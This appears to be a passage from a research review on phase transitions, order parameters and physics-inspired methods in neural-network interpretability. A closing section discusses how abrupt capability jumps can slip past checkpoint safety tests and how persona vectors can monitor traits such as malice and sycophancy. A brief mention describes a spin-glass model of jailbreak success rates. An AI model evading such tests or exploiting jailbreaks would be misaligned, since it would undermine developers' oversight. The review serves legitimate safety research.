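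The positional-semantic model illustrates the test for an explanation. In the positional solution, the overlap m measures how strongly the head uses the positional encodings. Suppose we subtract from the trained weights their component along the first token's encoding. This sets m to zero and hardly affects θ, the overlap with the teacher's weights. It also slightly reduces the norm of the weight vector, so we scale up what remains to preserve the variance of the projections. Swapping the two tokens should then no longer change how much attention each gives the other. This must hold in this model, because position has no other way to affect attention. In a language model, position might affect attention in several ways, so the prediction would need to be tested by experiment.

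### Which results pass which test

Several measures are good markers. Prefix matching finds induction heads in models of many sizes and families, and the local learning coefficient revealed stages that nobody had specified in advance. Arnold and colleagues' comparison of output distributions also finds unexpected changes, though some of its peaks did not separate two lasting regimes.

Forecasts are rarer. Aoyama and colleagues' formula can predict when the induction-head transition will happen, but it doesn't explain the timing. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a forecast based on a proposed mechanism. In 2023, Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Training penalises large weights, and memorising more examples takes more weight, while a general rule takes the same weight however many examples it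 covers. If memorising took 1 unit of weight per example and the rule took 500 in total, memorising would take less weight below 500 examples. A network that had learned the rule from 2,000 examples should therefore lose it if training continued on only 300. Varma and colleagues predicted this reversal, called ungrokking, and then observed it. They also predicted and confirmed semi-grokking, in which the network generalises late and only partly. But nobody has shown that quantitative results on grokking carry over to the training of large language models.

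The best evidence that a phase transition explains behaviour comes from experiments that change how a mechanism forms. An induction head normally relies on a copy head in an earlier layer, so a one-layer model can't build the circuit. Olsson and colleagues supplied the copy head's contribution by mixing information about the preceding token into each key. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models went through the transition earlier. Chen and colleagues (2024) studied models that fill in missing words. In these models, heads that attend to grammatically related words appeared during a sharp drop in the loss, before scores on a grammar test improved. Suppressing this attention pattern delayed the improvement.

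Neither intervention changed only an order parameter, since both altered training and could have had other effects. Baherwani and colleagues came closer when they imposed attention patterns from later in training on an earlier checkpoint, because the checkpoint's weights stayed the same.

Passing such a test doesn't guarantee that we understand the mechanism. Researchers can find a "refusal vector" by subtracting a model's average activation on requests it accepts from its average activation on requests it refuses. Adding or removing this direction strongly changes how often the model refuses. But as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, this intervention may affect several features at once or work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The function vectors that Adler and colleagues extracted have the same limitation.

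Some transitions may also result from several components rather than one. In a controlled setting, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that many heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually and that their contributions were mostly additive, although the overall change was sharp. A sum of gradual curves is no steeper, relative to its total, than the steepest of them, so the sharpness probably came from how the model converts the sum into probabilities.

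### The circularity objection

Calculating the overlap θ requires the teacher's weights, which Cui and colleagues had because they built the teacher. Nobody has a teacher's weights to compare a language model with. To define a corresponding overlap, researchers would first have to find the pattern that a head has learned to respond to, which is what interpretability researchers are trying to discover. By then they would already know much of the mechanism, and the order parameter would add only a record of when it formed.

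Guessing is very unlikely to find the pattern. In a model whose vectors have 5,000 entries, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.014 with the right one, so its overlap would stay close to zero throughout the transition.

Measurements on real networks often have the same problem. A progress measure is a number calculated from a network's internals that changes continuously as a mechanism forms. Researchers usually derive it from the finished mechanism and then calculate it at earlier checkpoints, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes. Nanda and colleagues could track the circuit for modular addition only after they had worked out that it used sines and cosines.

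A measure designed this way can also misrepresent earlier stages of training. Different components can carry out the same algorithm at different times, and some induction heads later become function vector heads. A measure that follows only the heads that do a job at the end of training will stay low while other heads do that job earlier. It would then show a transition when the model's behaviour hardly changed.

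The objection is strongest against the claim that order parameters can discover mechanisms, and matters less when they are used to forecast when a known mechanism will form. Researchers may also need to analyse a recurring mechanism in detail only once. They had to take small models apart to understand induction heads, but they could then measure prefix matching in much larger ones.

### Finding the pattern without knowing it

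Physicists can often choose an order parameter by looking at a system's symmetries. With no outside field, reversing every spin in a magnet leaves its energy unchanged, so nothing favours up over down, but a cold magnet still settles in one direction. A suitable order parameter is zero when the state has the symmetry and non-zero when it doesn't, and the magnetisation is the simplest example. Lavie and colleagues used symmetry in a similar way to identify the two attention patterns in their copying task.

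Attention heads have a symmetry too, because swapping all the weights of two heads in the same layer leaves the network's output unchanged. Heads start out interchangeable and then specialise, so we can measure how different they have become without knowing what any of them does. But this measurement doesn't show whether the difference is useful, as Catteau and colleagues' results on scarce data showed. Ordinary text also has few exact symmetries that could single out a particular pattern, such as the one for closing a bracket.

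Automatic detection is probably the better reply. George Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the local learning coefficient separately for each head of a two-layer attention-only transformer, changing only that head's weights. Heads with similar functions had similar curves during training, so the researchers could group them without specifying types beforehand. They also repeated the estimates on particular kinds of text. On code, for example, disturbing the induction heads raised the loss much more than disturbing a group of first-layer heads.

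This work uncovered a previously undocumented circuit that handles multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have other tokens between them. Heads with a high coefficient tended to memorise more multigrams, while heads with a low coefficient tended to follow simple rules such as induction or bracket matching. The result shows that the circularity can be avoided, at least in a small model. But the coefficient only grouped the heads, and researchers still had to examine them to learn what they did. The estimates also take a lot of computation, and this version of the method has so far worked only on toy models.

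### Patching as a small push

Testing a proposed mechanism requires interventions, and even a small language model allows too many to try them all. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, replaces one internal activation in the first run with its value from the second, and observes how the output changes. A model with 12 layers has 1,200 places to patch on a 100-token prompt, and the researcher can change the vector at each place in many directions.

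Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, apply linear response theory, which physicists use to predict how a system reacts to a small disturbance. They treat the residual stream as a field, with one vector at each layer ℓ and token position x, and a patch as a push of size ε in a direction J. The output y is a difference between two logits, such as "Madrid" minus "London". The predicted change is

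δy ≈ ε a(ℓ, x) · J

where a, the sensitivity, is the gradient of y with respect to the vector at that place. If a is (3, −1), J is (0.6, 0.8) and ε is 0.5, the logit difference should rise by 0.5. A single backward pass through the network gives the sensitivity at every place, so dot products can replace a great many separate experiments. Researchers already use this shortcut under the name of attribution patching. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez add a theory of how a push spreads through the network and test where the approximation holds.

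They tested GPT-2 models on prompts about capital cities. At one place in the network, they pushed in two directions, first separately and then together. They measured how far the response departed from a straight line and how far the combined effect differed from the sum of the separate ones. Both relative errors stayed mostly below 0.20 over the range they plotted, though they chose 0.20 only as a visual guide. Across many places and directions, the measured effects broadly followed the predictions, but the evidence is a plot without a summary statistic. The fit was almost perfect at some places, while others were strongly nonlinear, so no single limit on the linear regime applies throughout the network.

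Another test compared two runs. In the first, a push travelled to an intermediate layer. The disturbance it caused there was then inserted directly into a second, fresh run. The results in later layers agreed best for medium-sized pushes. Very small pushes were hard to measure reliably, and the linear approximation failed for large ones.

They also tried pushes taken from real prompts, using 20 pairs of countries. For one pair, they subtracted the final-token vector for "The capital of Spain is" from the one for "The capital of France is" and added the difference to the Spain run, which moved the output towards "Paris". The sensitivities predicted such shifts with a small median relative error over the tested range, and in GPT-2 Medium the target answer usually ranked about as high as it did for the real prompt. Accurate prediction was easier because only one layer remained after the push,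 which left little room for nonlinear effects. Pushes in early layers had little effect. By the late layers, the model has probably already retrieved the answer, in which case the push carries "Paris" but doesn't show how the model gets there from "France".

The study's method could help to test a phase transition, though the study did not look at one. If an order parameter is the activation along some direction, researchers can use the sensitivity to predict the effect of changing that activation alone, then check the prediction with a patch. They could do this at checkpoints before and after a transition.

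The approximation may be least reliable close to the transition. In the mean-field magnet with a weak outside field h, the magnetisation satisfies m = tanh(βm + h). For β below 1, linear response predicts m ≈ h/(1 − β). With h = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the prediction is 0.1 and the true value is about 0.097. At β = 0.99, the prediction is 1.0 and the true value is about 0.275. As the magnet approaches the transition, it becomes more sensitive to the field, and the range of fields over which its response is linear shrinks.

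Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez also hope to work out which patch would produce a desired effect, and to use a small model as a guide to where to patch a larger one, but they have tested neither idea. Their measurements also give little support to a short description of how pushes spread. One vector's response to a push on another was distributed over many entries of a large matrix, so keeping only the largest entries would lose much of the response.

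### Programmes that bet on physics

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to base interpretability on renormalisation, which physicists use to work out which details of a system still matter at larger scales. The chain of spins that interact only with their neighbours is a simple example. Let K be the coupling between neighbours, relative to the temperature. If we average over every second spin, the remaining spins form another chain with a weaker coupling K′, given by

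tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

Repeating this step from K = 1 gives about 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11. The coupling shrinks towards zero, so spins that are far apart are almost unrelated, and the chain has no ordered phase. Physicists call a quantity irrelevant if it shrinks under this procedure and relevant if it grows.

For a neural network, the aim is to keep the features relevant at a chosen level of detail and to put a limit on the effect of everything else. A sparse autoencoder, which extracts a dictionary of features from a model's activations, may learn one feature for scientists when the dictionary is small, and separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer when it is larger. The coarser feature is safe to use only if the differences between scientists don't affect the behaviour in question.

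Greenspan and colleagues call this separation of scales. They want a guarantee that no disturbance to the discarded details, however unlikely, can change the chosen output by more than a stated amount. A low average error does not guarantee this. If discarding the details changes one output in 10,000 by 10 units and leaves the rest unchanged, the average error is only 0.001, but the changed output could be an important one.

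Phase transitions are secondary in this plan. The paper uses "crossover" for any point at which different features start to matter, whether or not a phase transition occurs there, and allows that smooth changes may be as important as sharp ones. The programme therefore depends less on transitions being real, but its success would provide little evidence about whether they explain behaviour.

So far, the programme consists more of plans than results. Its proposed toy model with a known hierarchy of features, and its general tool for finding such hierarchies in real models, are both left to future work. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that critical behaviour may occur in neural networks only under restricted conditions, or not at all, and that guarantees from idealised models may weaken in realistic ones. They also warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink under averaging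 but still affect large-scale behaviour. A method that discarded these features would fail in the cases where a guarantee is most valuable.

Several of them work at Principles of Intelligence, an AI safety organisation formerly called PIBBSS. It coordinates a wider programme of physics-informed interpretability and has an internal research division, PIRAMID, with teams for learning theory, interpretability tools and artificial datasets. The theory team hopes to produce a case study in which a statistic derived from theory both predicts and explains a change in how well a network generalises or what it can do. The team wants to extend this work from a toy model to a realistic one.

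PIRAMID's published work covers earlier steps. It includes a preprint on what mean-field Bayesian networks can learn, a method for identifying features from how training on one input affects the output for another, and two papers on artificial data with a known hierarchical structure. At a PIRAMID workshop in April 2026, Indranil Halder presented a spin-glass model of jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a language model's safety training. The spin-glass model describes how an attack's success rate grows with the number of attempts, and Halder and his collaborators checked it against a range of realistic attacks. This is a promising use of physics for prediction, but predicting how often an attack will succeed doesn't require knowing which part of the network it exploits.

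### Circuits without phases

Researchers who study circuits can explain a lot without mentioning phases. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* sets the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, and cites progress in finding simpler and "rigorously-faithful" circuits. The induction circuit explains why a model continues A B C A B with C, and this explanation is equally good whether the circuit formed in 100 training steps or 100,000.

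Naomi Saphra argued in 2023 that researchers can fully understand a model's internals only by studying how they developed, because someone who sees only the final checkpoint may misjudge what a structure does or where it came from. Olsson and colleagues' change to the architecture supports part of this argument, since researchers can't run the same test by removing heads from a finished model. They still need to explain how a circuit works, even when they know how it developed.

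Circuits and phase transitions often explain different things. A circuit explains how a head attends by content, while Cui and colleagues' threshold explains why attending by content becomes a better solution than attending by position when there is enough training data. Repairing a finished model usually requires the circuit, but the threshold may matter more when choosing how much data to train on. Order parameters can also be useful without a transition, as when Tiberi and colleagues used them to choose which heads to remove.

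*What's the difference*, a 2026 blog post, distinguishes "Physics of AI" from what people usually mean by interpretability. It says that AI and physics are not fully analogous but that researchers can still borrow methods from physics. On this view, studying phase transitions could be good science about training even if it did little to explain individual outputs.

### Abrupt changes and safety tests

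If a capability can appear after a small increase in training time or model size, tests on an earlier checkpoint or a smaller model give limited assurance about the final one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives this as its main safety argument for studying transitions. Suppose a developer tests for a dangerous ability every 10,000 steps, and the ability takes 500 steps to form. The model could pass the test at step 50,000 and have the full ability by step 50,500, and the developer would not find out for another 9,500 steps. If the ability took 100,000 steps to form, the developer would have several chances to detect it while it was partly developed.

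The argument holds even if the change isn't a phase transition in the physicist's sense, because a smooth change that starts and finishes between two tests is just as easy to miss. Someone sceptical about phase transitions in language models should therefore still take the argument seriously.

Measuring the model's internals might give some warning of a change in behaviour. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that attention circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was on a plateau, before it improved rapidly. The grammatical attention patterns also formed before scores on the grammar test improved. But in nearly all such studies, researchers first saw the change in behaviour and then searched earlier checkpoints for signs of it. If they examined 50 internal measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of moving shortly before the change by coincidence, two or three would look like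 warnings. A proper test requires choosing a measure and a threshold beforehand, and nobody has yet done this successfully with the local learning coefficient. Transitions that start without growing fluctuations would be even harder to anticipate.

Developers can sometimes forecast abrupt changes without studying a model's internals. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in less capable models. They measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, and could then use small models to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Jones and colleagues (2025) used a small sample of queries to estimate the risk of rare harmful outputs across up to a thousand times as many queries. Both methods require someone to specify the behaviour in advance.

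A general transition detector can flag a jump without showing which behaviour will follow. Quite different mechanisms can produce the same kind of jump, so the developer would still have to identify circuits and test behaviour to find out what had formed.

The task is easier when developers know which trait they are worried about. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Software can extract such a vector from a written description of the trait. During fine-tuning, movement along the vector correlates strongly with changes in the model's personality, and steering along it during training can limit how much of the trait the model acquires.

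A persona vector works much like an overlap with a pattern that the developer chooses. The circularity objection therefore matters little here, because the developer wants to monitor a known trait, not discover an unknown one. The method doesn't need a phase transition either. However, it can't detect a trait that nobody has thought to describe.

To act on any of these signals, a developer would have to choose an acceptable range for it in advance, measure it at each checkpoint, intervene when it leaves that range, and then test whether the intervention worked. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system carries out all of them at scale.
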